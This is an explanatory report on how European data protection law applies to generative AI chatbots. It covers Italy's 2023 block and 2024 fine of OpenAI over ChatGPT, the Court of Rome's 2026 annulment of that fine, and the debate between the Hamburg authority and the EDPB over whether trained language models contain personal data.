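# Data protection regulators and personal data in generative AI

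## What does European data protection law ask of a company that builds a chatbot?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's data protection law. Since May 2018, it has governed what companies, public bodies and other organisations may do with information about living people. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, came later. Companies train the models behind them on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the open web and a good deal of it about people. The GDPR has no chapter on such models, so regulators have had to apply its general rules. Regulators began doing this seriously in the spring of 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT.

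A fictional example makes the rules easier to follow. Katrin teaches violin in Tartu, Estonia. Her music school's website lists her full name and work telephone number, a local newspaper once reviewed one of her concerts, and years ago she used her own name to ask about her tendonitis on a health forum. An American company is building a chatbot that it will offer in Estonia.

### Personal data, processing and the controller

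Article 4 of the GDPR, which Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD) reproduces in *Chapter I*, defines the basic terms. Personal data means "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Information can identify someone without naming them. If the school has only one violin teacher, "the violin teacher at the music school" identifies Katrin as well as her name does.

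The definition of personal data has no exception for information that is already public, so the school's web page counts. The legal scholar Ruschemeier (2025) points out in *Generative AI and data protection* that a chatbot's statement about a real person is personal data even if it is false.

Processing is any operation on personal data, including collecting, storing, consulting, using, disclosing and erasing it. The controller is whoever decides why and how the processing happens, and is responsible for it. The American company decides which web pages to collect and what to build from them, so it is the controller for that work. If a bank later puts the company's model into its customer helpdesk for its own purposes, the bank also becomes a controller, for the processing in the helpdesk.

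### Where the chatbot handles Katrin's details

The company first collects Katrin's details by web scraping, the automated copying of public web pages. Its software copies the school's page, the concert review, the forum thread and a vast number of other pages. At this stage the company holds ordinary text in which anyone could search for her name. The text also mentions her tendonitis, which is health data, and Article 9 forbids anyone to process health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

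The next step is training. A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has a number, called a weight or parameter, and a large model has billions of these. At the start the weights are arbitrary and the network's output is gibberish. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, and the network computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Suppose the text is "Katrin teaches the violin" and the network, given the first three words, assigns "violin" a probability of 1 in 500. The program calculates how each weight affected that result and adjusts the weights slightly, so that "violin" would now get a probability of perhaps 1 in 490. It repeats this over the whole collection of text.

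Training produces a file of numbers, called parameters. The file has no entry for Katrin, and deleting the scraped pages afterwards does not change it, but those pages helped determine the numbers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the national authorities agree common positions, addressed this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion describes parameters as representing statistical relationships in the training data, and adds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in them and may in some cases come out again.

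Engineers use "memorisation" for a model's retention of particular training data and "extraction" for getting that data back out. According to Ruschemeier, models most often memorise text that occurs more than once in the training data, and larger models memorise more than smaller ones. A celebrity's biography is therefore more likely to be memorised than Katrin's forum post, though a model can also memorise text that appears only once. The EDPB and the Hamburg data protection authority disagree about whether a model's parameters can be personal data.

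Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which the EDPB draws on here, a model needs other components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. In a chatbot, these include the window where people type, the store of past conversations, filters on inputs and outputs, and often a web search.

Without changing the model's parameters, the company can add a filter that stops the chatbot from printing Katrin's name. When the chatbot answers a question about her correctly, the information may come entirely from the school's website, which the system has just looked up, rather than from the parameters.

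Katrin's details also turn up in conversations with the chatbot. She asks it for help with a letter to her landlord and types in her address and rent. The EDPB calls this first-party data because the controller got it from the person it concerns. The father of one of her pupils asks for help with a complaint about her and describes a lesson that went badly. Katrin has no reason to suspect that this conversation exists. The company may keep both conversations and use them to train the next version of the model, alongside the school's page and the concert review.

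Finally, the company processes Katrin's personal data again when the chatbot produces output about her. For example, a stranger asks who she is, and the chatbot answers that she teaches the violin in Tartu, which is true, and that a previous school dismissed her, which is false. The network produces likely sequences of words, which can be false. Both statements are personal data because they are about an identifiable person.

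### A legal basis for each use

No company may process personal data simply because it would be useful. Article 6, in the CNPD's *Chapter II*, requires at least one of six legal bases:

- the person's consent to one or more specific purposes
- a contract with the person that makes the processing necessary
- a legal obligation on the controller
- the protection of somebody's vital interests
- a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority
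- the legitimate interests of the controller or of someone else

A legal basis for one operation does not automatically cover another. The taskforce that the EDPB set up on ChatGPT therefore looked separately at collecting, preparing and training on data, at prompts and output, and at training on prompts, according to the law firm William Fry's summary of its report. In Katrin's case, the company needs the text of her request to write the letter to her landlord, and a contract with her might justify that use. But it can write the letter without using the details of her rent to train a future model, so the contract would not automatically justify that training.

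Legitimate interest is the legal basis that matters most for training, and the EDPB sets out a three-step test for it. First, the controller must identify an interest that is lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real at present, not speculative. Second, the processing must be necessary for that interest, meaning that it serves the interest and that no less intrusive way of pursuing it exists. Third, in a balancing exercise, the interests, rights and freedoms of the people concerned must not override the controller's interest. The controller must meet all three conditions, so a company with an excellent reason and no alternative still cannot rely on legitimate interest if the balance goes against it.

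### What the company owes, and what Katrin can demand

A company that has a legal basis must also meet the duties Article 5 imposes on every controller. Three of these duties recur in the cases about chatbots.

Transparency means that people must be able to learn what happens to their data. When a company gets someone's data from a source other than that person, Article 14 (in *Chapter III Rights of the data subject*) still requires the company to tell them who it is, what it is doing with the data, on what legal basis, and where the data came from, normally within a month. The article makes an exception where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A company that scrapes the web will naturally want to rely on this exception, but it must still protect people in other ways, for example by publishing the information.

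The accuracy principle requires personal data to be correct and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Under Article 5, inaccuracy depends on the purpose of the processing, which leaves room for argument about how the rule applies to a machine that produces plausible text.

The accountability principle requires the company to comply with the law and to be able to show that it does. If a regulator asks how the company weighed Katrin's interests, the company must therefore give a documented answer.

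Katrin also has rights that she can exercise herself:

- Access (Article 15). She can ask whether the company processes data about her and, if it does, get a copy, together with whatever the company knows about their source.
- Rectification (Article 16). She can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed.
- Erasure (Article 17). She can have data deleted on certain grounds, among them that the processing was unlawful or that she has successfully objected to it. Freedom of expression and information can defeat the request, as can several other exceptions.
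- Objection (Article 21). Where the company relies on legitimate interest, she can object for reasons to do with her own situation. The company must then stop, unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override her interests or needs the data for legal claims.

The company has one month to tell a person what it has done about her request, and can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous. If it refuses, it must give reasons and tell her that she can complain to an authority or go to court. Under Article 11, a company that can show it is unable to identify the person in its data need not grant access, rectification or erasure, unless she supplies the information that makes identification possible.

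These requirements work well for a customer database, where an employee can look up Katrin's entry and change it, but a language model's weights contain no such entry.

### Who enforces the rules

Each EU country has at least one independent data protection authority. Germany has a federal authority and state authorities, including Hamburg's. Article 58, in the CNPD's *Chapter VI*, gives all these authorities the same powers. An authority can demand information and inspect premises. It can also reprimand a company, order it to correct or erase data, ban the processing temporarily or permanently, and impose a fine. The company can challenge any of these measures in court.

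Article 83 caps fines for the more serious infringements at 20 million euros or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 2 billion euros could be fined up to 80 million euros, and one with a turnover of 300 million up to 20 million. These infringements include breaches of the Article 5 principles, of the rule on legal bases and of people's rights, so this cap applies to nearly everything described so far.

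Katrin can complain to the Estonian authority free of charge, or have an association complain for her. Which authority then decides depends on where the company is based. If its European head office is in Dublin, the one-stop shop makes the Irish authority its lead authority and the only one it deals with on cross-border processing. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They can object, and if the lead authority does not accept an objection, the EDPB settles the dispute. The Estonian authority can keep a case that affects people only in Estonia, unless the Irish authority takes it over.

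Article 3 of the GDPR extends the law to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the Union, even free of charge. A company without an EU base has no lead authority, so every national authority can act on its own territory. *Competence, tasks and powers*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, cites Recital 122, under which an authority's competence covers a company from outside the Union that targets residents of its country. The company may face some thirty regulators, which may disagree with each other.

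OpenAI had no EU establishment when ChatGPT appeared and did not have one until February 2024, according to BABL AI's *EDPB Taskforce Report Highlights GDPR Compliance Issues for ChatGPT*. The EDPB created its taskforce in April 2023 to coordinate the separate national investigations.

### Decisions, opinions and discussion papers

Little of what regulators publish about AI binds a company directly, but a decision under Article 58 does. In such a decision, the regulator names the company and finds an infringement or orders a measure. The decision takes effect unless a court suspends or annuls it. When the EDPB settles a dispute between authorities, its decision binds them, and the lead authority must issue its own final decision to the company based on the EDPB's.

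Any national authority can ask the EDPB for an opinion on a question of general application, as the Irish authority did about AI models on 4 September 2024. The opinion that followed in December gives authorities a framework for judging individual cases, but does not rule on whether any particular company broke the law. The EDPB says authorities should take "utmost account" of it while judging each case themselves. The opinion is not binding in itself, but if an authority departs from it, Article 65 lets another authority concerned, or the European Commission, bring the matter before the board for a binding decision.

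A discussion paper is not legally binding. Article 58 allows authorities to address the public on any data protection question, and companies can learn from such a paper how its authors currently interpret the law. The same is true of working papers from expert groups, such as the one on language models announced in *Berlin Group adopts working papers on LLMs and data sharing* (2024), a press release from Germany's federal data protection authority (BfDI). These papers can be influential, but courts are free to ignore them.

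In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that is not yet binding. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that they want to keep the existing definition, and that the European Parliament still had to settle its own position before negotiations could start.

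## Why did Italy block ChatGPT and fine OpenAI, and why was the fine annulled?

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations instead of their own, because errors in a few lines of code had sent part of the service's traffic to the wrong users. For subscribers to the paid version, ChatGPT Plus, the bug may also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry date of credit cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), put the number affected at 1.2% of the subscribers active during a nine-hour window. Up to 440 of the people affected were in Italy. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day.

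This was a small data breach, but press reports about it led the Garante to examine ChatGPT as a whole. It suspected that OpenAI did not properly tell people what it did with their data and had no legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT also produced false information about people, and nothing stopped children under the minimum age of 13 from signing up.

On 30 March the Garante's president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, so the order effectively blocked the service.

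### The nine conditions

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI did nine things:

1. publish a notice explaining to everyone, including people who do not use ChatGPT, how it collects their data for training and what rights they have
2. give people in Italy an online tool for objecting to the use of data about them that it got from others
3. give them a tool for correcting false data about them in ChatGPT's output, or for erasing the data if correction is technically impossible
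4. link to the notice where new users can read it before they register, and show it to existing users
5. stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interest
6. let users object to training on their conversations, if it chooses legitimate interest
7. ask everyone connecting from Italy for their age and turn away minors
8. submit a plan by 31 May for real age verification, and have it running by 30 September
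9. run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven requirements. It had published a notice about training, chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis, and put up forms through which Europeans could object or ask for erasure. It was still researching how to make corrections, so people could meanwhile send requests by email or through one of these forms. New users now had to enter a date of birth, and those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent had agreed. For stricter checks in Italy, OpenAI later hired the company Yoti, which can estimate age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years. Yoti passes on only the result of the check and a session number.

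Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) says that within weeks the block changed a product that hundreds of millions of people used. That is fair, since OpenAI told the Garante that non-users could not opt out of training until the authority intervened.

The Garante was dissatisfied with how OpenAI tried to meet the ninth condition. On 15 May, the deadline, *La Repubblica* printed an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati. OpenAI also bought space in that day's *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, made a web page and offered the Garante an educational video. It had not cleared any of this with the Garante, which objected strongly three days later. OpenAI then proposed messages on national television and radio, but the Garante thought these were unlikely to reach enough people.

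### Decision 755

The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024. It adopted its decision, number 755, on 2 November and announced it on 20 December.

OpenAI argued that the GDPR did not apply to it when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, because it had released a free research preview with an interface in English. It said its duties began only once people in the EU had discovered the preview and used it as a service. The Garante replied that the GDPR applied from the day of the launch, because the legal test is whether a company intends to offer a service, and OpenAI had put a free, easy-to-use product online for the whole world.

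The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis before launching ChatGPT. This is narrower than Cross-Border Data Forum's description of the finding as training "without an adequate legal basis". OpenAI said it had relied on legitimate interest for training and on its contract with users for providing the service, but its first draft of an assessment of legitimate interest dated from 24 February 2023, nearly three months after the launch. Under the accountability principle, that was enough for an infringement, whatever the quality of the assessment.

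The privacy policy in force at the time of the block was in English only and covered only users' data, so people who did not use ChatGPT could not learn from it how OpenAI used theirs. OpenAI told users in the policy that it used their data to "improve" its services, but the Garante thought nobody would take this to mean training a language model. OpenAI answered that it had published more than 170 posts, papers and other documents since 2016, some of which explained that it trained on public web data. The Garante saw no reason why ordinary people would have looked for them.

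OpenAI said that neither the GDPR nor Italian law requires age verification. The Garante relied on the company's own terms, which required users under 18 to have parental permission. OpenAI claimed a contract with these users as its legal basis for processing their data, but without any checks it could not show that the contracts were valid. The Garante dropped a further charge under Article 8, on children's consent, because OpenAI was not relying on consent.

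OpenAI had reported the March bug to the Irish authority within the 72 hours that Article 33 allows, expecting it to inform the other authorities. OpenAI was about to set up an Irish subsidiary, but the subsidiary did not exist on the day of the bug. OpenAI therefore had no lead authority and should have notified every authority whose residents the bug affected. In defence of its information campaign, OpenAI pleaded good faith, a short deadline and the lack of a marketing department, but the Garante rejected all these arguments.

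It divided the fine as follows. The dates on which it considered each infringement complete became important in court.

| Infringement | Complete on | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| No proof of a legal basis before launch; poor transparency; no age checks | 30 November 2022 | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to notify Italy of the breach | 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
| Inadequate information campaign | 15 May 2023 | €5,680,000 |
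| Total | | €15,000,000 |

More than a third of the fine was thus for failing to meet the condition on a publicity campaign. The Garante considered that failure serious because OpenAI's return to Italy had depended on the nine conditions. It treated the breach that OpenAI had not reported to it as minor, because few people were affected and OpenAI had fixed the problem quickly and told the Irish regulator. For the group of three violations, it counted as affected 1.8 million monthly users in Italy and potentially every Italian with information about them on the web. It also found OpenAI grossly negligent for launching a worldwide service without even minimal compliance.

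The total fine was about 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover of roughly 948 million euros. The 4% cap would have allowed about 38 million. The Garante also ordered a new six-month information campaign. OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period, according to Dataconomy's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (2024). That would put the revenue at a little over 750,000 euros.

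The Garante passed two of the biggest questions to Ireland: whether legitimate interest can justify training ChatGPT on the data of users and non-users, and whether false output breaks the accuracy principle. It considered itself competent only for infringements that had ended before Ireland became the lead authority. It classed both matters as continuing, because OpenAI was still relying on legitimate interest for training and ChatGPT was still producing errors.

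### Why the Court of Rome annulled the decision

OpenAI had incorporated its subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug. An establishment under the GDPR requires real and lasting activity, so incorporation alone was not enough. The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI Ireland as OpenAI's single establishment in the EU on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Italian proceedings began and almost nine months before the fine.

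OpenAI challenged the fine on ten grounds. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended payment on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full 15 million euros. On 18 March 2026 the court accepted the first ground, that the Garante was the wrong authority, and annulled the whole decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

The GDPR has no explicit rule for a company that acquires its first EU establishment in the middle of a case. The judge, Damiana Colla, therefore relied on the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019, which addresses such changes, and treated it as authoritative guidance, though not as law. According to the EDPB, a company that creates a main or single establishment during a proceeding benefits from the one-stop shop, and any pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been adopted. Italy had opened its case lawfully but had not decided it by 15 February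 2024, so it should have sent the whole file to Ireland.

The Garante had read the opinion as covering only continuing infringements, relying on a paragraph in which the EDPB wrote that the questions before it "mainly" concerned these. Colla took "mainly" to show that the opinion also covers other infringements. On the wording alone, the dispute is closer than the judgment suggests. In the same paragraph, which she quotes, the EDPB also wrote that an infringement must last for some time for a change of establishment to occur during it. She took this as a remark about which cases are common. Cross-Border Data Forum notes that the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce also mentioned the transfer of pending cases in connection with continuing infringements.

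Her practical argument is stronger. An authority's competence has to be clear before anyone examines the merits. A final decision has a date that everyone can check, but under the Garante's approach a court would first have to work out what kind of infringement had taken place and when it ended, which is often uncertain. In decision 755, for example, the Garante declared the transparency infringement complete on launch day, but when it set the fine it said the same infringement had lasted four months, until the block. Splitting a case by type of infringement also leaves two authorities working on one company's conduct, as happened here.

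The Garante also invoked the principle that the law in force at the time of an infringement governs it. Colla answered that the law had stayed the same and only a fact had changed, namely where OpenAI was established. She also concluded that no exception allowed the Garante to act despite the one-stop shop. The exceptions cover cases that affect only one country, urgent provisional measures, and cases the lead authority declines to handle. She added that other authorities investigating OpenAI had passed their files to Ireland.

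The court did not examine the other nine grounds. In these, OpenAI had argued, among other things, that the GDPR did not apply at launch, that it had committed none of the infringements and that the fine was excessive. It had also argued that, even on the Garante's own reasoning, the infringements were continuing. No court has therefore ruled on whether the launch of ChatGPT broke the GDPR. The judgment also does not affect the 2023 block, because OpenAI had challenged only the fine and the second campaign.

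### Can anyone still punish the launch?

The court published its reasoning on 28 May 2026. A week later, the legal scholar Theodore Christakis and the data protection lawyer Giulio Monga attacked it on the European Law Blog. Their summary, *Establish, Then Escape?* (Christakis and Monga, 2026), accuses the court of erasing the difference between finished and continuing infringements "without examining it". This is unfair, because the judge gave several reasons for rejecting the distinction.

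Their other objection is harder to answer. The court explained why Italy had lost jurisdiction over the case but not how Ireland could have gained it. Ireland's role depends on OpenAI having an establishment there, and OpenAI had none in November 2022. If Ireland cannot punish conduct from before OpenAI was established there, no regulator can. The clearest example is the failure to notify Italy of the breach, because the deadline passed on 23 March 2023, one day before OpenAI Ireland came into existence.

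The GDPR's definition of cross-border processing, which the judge quotes, supports them. Both of its alternatives apply only if the company has at least one establishment in the Union. Read literally, the definition does not cover what OpenAI did at launch, and the one-stop shop applies only to cross-border processing.

Christakis and Monga warn that other companies could avoid fines in the same way. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot whose operator has no EU establishment. If the operator gained a recognised establishment a month before one of these authorities issued a fine, that fine and all other pending fines would be invalid.

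The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), reads the ruling more favourably. In its view, the court adapted competence to new facts, as European rules already provided, and the allegations remain open because the Irish authority will "presumably" take them up. The EDPB had defended the final-decision rule partly because it reduces the risk that no authority considers itself responsible. That aim is sensible, but it does not by itself give Ireland power over conduct from before February 2024. The court's rule is clearer for companies and regulators, but its critics have the better argument on what happens to old infringements. The critics suggest that the EU Court of Justice should decide.

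A single judge at first instance made the ruling. In early June 2026, PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reported that the Garante might still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court. There appears to be no public report of an appeal since then, or of an Irish decision on the file.

### What other authorities have done

Italy was one of several countries to investigate ChatGPT. Spain's authority opened a case in 2023, as did several German state authorities. France's authority received at least five complaints, and Poland's authority acted on a complaint by the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik about invented biographical details. By March 2026, none of these other authorities had published a final decision on the launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. Shortly after the Italian fine, an official from one EU country had said its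 decision on OpenAI was ready and would be published very soon.

Christakis and Monga call decision 755 the only GDPR fine ever imposed on a generative AI launch, but the Garante has also fined other generative AI companies. In February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, it restricted Replika, a companion chatbot from the American company Luka, and in 2025 it fined Luka 5 million euros. In July 2026 it fined the American operator of Character.AI, where users chat with virtual characters, 158,000 euros. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, a wire report, lists poor information for users, weak protection of minors and the late appointment of an EU representative as reasons for that fine. Only companies without an EU establishment need such a representative, so no lead authority in another EU country could take over the case from Italy.

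The Garante has also blocked DeepSeek in Italy, and that block was still in force in March 2026. In July 2023, South Korea's data protection commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (roughly 2,500 euros) for reporting the March 2023 bug too late.

Ireland's data protection authority, which now has the OpenAI files, has acted over another chatbot without imposing a fine. In August 2024 it asked the High Court for an urgent order to stop X, formerly Twitter, from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The case ended in September after X agreed to permanently stop using the posts, and the court did not rule on whether the training had been lawful.

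## Does a trained language model contain personal data?

By the time a regulator finds that a company trained a model unlawfully, other companies may already be using it. Whether the GDPR applies to the model itself depends on whether its parameters are personal data. If they are, anyone who stores, shares or runs the model is processing personal data and needs a legal basis, and people can ask for access to whatever the model holds about them. If they are not, the GDPR still covers the training and later conversations with the model, but not the parameters.

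### Hamburg's answer

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that trained language models do not contain personal data. Its argument starts with tokens, the short pieces into which software cuts text before a model processes it. For example, the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied) becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. The same tokens turn up in many other places. "Ogen" also ends *personenbezogen*, the German for "personal" in "personal data", and "gel" plus "b" makes *gelb*, yellow. According to the authority, training makes "ller" more likely in some contexts to follow "Mü" than "he", which would give *Mühe*, effort, but it does not store the name.

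Personal data must relate to a person. The EU Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but these point to a particular person or to something that person owns. "Mü" does not point to anyone, and its link to "ller" is a pattern in the German language. The authority therefore thinks a model contains nothing that relates to Mia Müller, whatever means someone might use to search it.

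Models do sometimes reproduce training text. The authority responds that a model generates its output afresh rather than looking it up, so a true statement about someone may match the training data by coincidence. It also argues that the Court counts only means of identification that are lawful and do not take disproportionate time, money and labour. Extracting training data from a model typically takes a targeted attack by experts, who then need the original data to check what they have found. Such an attack may also be a crime in Germany.

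The authority draws three conclusions:

- Storing a language model is not processing of personal data.
- People's rights to access, correction and erasure do not apply to the model, though they do apply to what goes into an AI system and what comes out.
- Training on personal data must comply with the GDPR, but a breach during training does not make it unlawful to use the model afterwards.

Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in October 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report.

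David Rosenthal replied to the Hamburg authority within days in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), published on the blog of the Swiss law firm VISCHER. Like a language model, a scanned CV saved as an image file consists of numbers, and no single pixel relates to anyone, yet the file contains personal data. Rosenthal argues that the Hamburg authority looked at tokens and the links between them, while a model spreads information across many layers of its network. Extracting personal data doesn't require an attack either. OpenAI's GPT-4o reliably answered 14 June 1946 to an ordinary question about Donald Trump's date of birth.

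This refutes the argument from tokens. That argument would also imply that no text file contains personal data, since a text file stores letters as numbers. The authority's point about effort still holds, but only for information that nobody can extract just by prompting the model.

### The EDPB's test

The EDPB rejected Hamburg's general answer in December 2024. Ireland had asked for an opinion because the national authorities had no common position on models. The request followed complaints by the privacy organisation noyb about AI training at Meta, X and other companies, according to EDRi's *The EDPB's Rorschach Test* (2025). The board had at most 14 weeks to issue its opinion. *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* (Jambert and De Cicco, 2025), a presentation by two members of the board's secretariat, lists the difficulty of consulting the public among the procedure's limits.

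In the EDPB's view, information can relate to a person whatever its form, even if only a machine can read it and nobody can see the connection. Some models can therefore never be anonymous, such as one tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it, or one built to answer questions about particular people from its training data.

Under the European Data Protection Board's test, a model that was not designed to provide personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of someone obtaining personal data about them from the model is "insignificant". This covers both extracting the data directly from the model and obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. An authority has to consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. It also has to consider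 unintended disclosure of the model. A model that anyone can download therefore needs to withstand more than one that only a company's employees can reach. An output filter can make it harder to obtain data through queries, but may do nothing against a person who has the model itself.

The board lists evidence that an authority should examine:

- which sources the company chose, and what it did to avoid collecting personal data
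- how it prepared the text, for example by filtering out irrelevant personal data or replacing names
- whether it used training methods that limit memorisation, above all differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much influence on the result
- what it did to make the model less likely to output personal data
- whether anyone audited the work, for instance by reviewing the code
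- how often and how well it tested the model against known kinds of attack
- what documents it can show, including risk assessments, test results and the advice of its data protection officer

No item on the list is decisive, and passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the test covered. If the authority is not convinced by the documents that the company made the model anonymous, it can find that the company breached the accountability principle.

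This goes against an argument that Markus Wünschelbaum, an adviser to the Hamburg commissioner, had made in a personal capacity in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024). He said that the GDPR does not recognise "probable" personal data and that an authority cannot fine a company because it thinks a model might contain some. Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, answered that an order to stop, delete or correct needs less proof than a fine. Under the board's approach, a company that claims its model is anonymous must prove it.

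Companies had hoped for a more definite opinion. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the text, and predicted that national authorities would diverge. A scholarly paper, *A critical assessment of EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, defends the board on the central point, arguing that it had to reject the "unfounded" claim that merely storing a model never involves processing personal data.

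### How much do models memorise about people?

Studies estimate that language models can memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025, *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*). These figures are not rates for personal data, because they include other memorised text, such as poems and code. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026), a presentation by two officials of Germany's federal authority, notes that many of the studies available in mid-2025 had this limitation.

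In 2023, researchers with a budget of 200 dollars got ChatGPT to reveal what Bloomberg Tax describes as 10,000 examples of identifiable data. This seems to refute the claim by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) that extracting such data takes disproportionate effort. The HmbBfDI replied that the 200 dollars paid only for the queries, not for the researchers' time and expertise or for comparing the results with nine terabytes of training data. This is a fair account of what the study required, but the researchers made the comparison to prove that the text came from the training data. A stranger who gets someone's real address from a chatbot can use it without that proof.

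Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tested 15 models, with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters, for memorised facts about 200 named people. The test data cover 243 kinds of fact from Wikidata, a public database. For each fact, the method compares the probability a model gives to the true statement with the probabilities it gives to false alternatives, using several wordings. If a model consistently gives "Katrin plays the violin" a higher probability than the same sentence with a cello, a flute or a trumpet, that suggests it has memorised the fact. Staufer found that memorisation correlates with the amount of information about a person on the web and with model size.

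Rosenthal's small experiment with GPT-4o illustrates partial memorisation. Rosenthal asked, in German, for Max Schrems's birthday at three settings of "temperature", which controls how readily a system picks less likely words. The answers were 9, 14 and 3 October 1987. A differently worded question produced 11 October. Rosenthal concluded that the model firmly associated Schrems with the month and year, but not the day. With the full first name, "Maximilian", it gave 11 October with fairly high probability, so the answer also depended on which form of the name was used. A handful of answers from one model cannot establish how often this happens, but varying the question is a sensible way to tell stored facts from invented ones.

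Hamburg's general claim does not hold for famous people, because an ordinary question is enough to obtain their personal data. A model has probably retained little or nothing about Katrin, whom only a few web pages mention. Under the EDPB's test, however, the likelihood of obtaining personal data has to be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a model that reliably gives a president's date of birth would fail even if it contained nothing about Katrin. She would then have a legal right to ask about the model, although it might hold no data to give her.

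### Can the same model be personal data for one company and not for another?

Rosenthal rejects Hamburg's answer but also thinks it wrong to treat every model as personal data. In his view, whether a model contains personal data for a particular company depends on whether the company's users are reasonably likely to enter prompts that bring such data out. That depends on both what they could type and what they have any interest in typing. A company that uses a model only to summarise its own technical manuals has no reason to ask about Trump's birthday, so for it the model contains no personal data. The provider of a public chatbot, however, has to expect questions about public figures.

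Rosenthal adds that such a provider could assume nobody will ask about anyone else, at least until someone does. This seems optimistic, because people look up neighbours, job applicants and their children's teachers, and a public chatbot is an obvious place to do it.

Nolte and colleagues go further than Rosenthal. They conclude that a model is personal data if someone can extract personal data from it with reasonable effort, and that uploading, downloading or storing such a model then needs a legal basis. They reject the Danish comparison of a model with a statistical report because nobody can query a report by entering a person's name.

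They also altered the model GPT-J 6B so that it completed a sentence about the surname of the US president with "Macron" instead of "Trump". When they asked in a different way, it still answered "Trump". They take the experiment as evidence that models store personal data and that people can edit them. It also shows how hard it is to remove a fact completely. Rosenthal objects to a broad rule on practical grounds, because many people have a language model on their computers without knowing it, and all of them would become controllers.

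The EU Court of Justice has since ruled on a related question in a case that did not involve AI. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on possible compensation. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so the writers could be identified only with additional information. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, decided that the SRB should have told the writers about Deloitte.

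In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the Court held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person", according to the CJEU's press release, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025). The data may not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people concerned. However, the SRB's duty to inform people depended on what the SRB itself could identify when it collected the comments, regardless of the position of Deloitte, the recipient. The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court called that regulation's definition of personal data essentially identical to the GDPR's, according to Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025).

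The ruling supports Rosenthal's premise that the answer can differ between holders of the same data, but it is harder to apply to chatbots. A recipient in Deloitte's position may have no access to the information that identifies the authors. With a model, the missing piece is a prompt, which anyone who knows Katrin's name can type. A company that runs a general chatbot can therefore hardly claim to be in Deloitte's position. A company that has built a model into invoice-sorting software, with no way to ask the model questions, has a better case. The ruling does not relieve the company that scraped Katrin's details of its duty to inform her, because that duty arises when the company collects the data and depends on whether the company itself can identify her.

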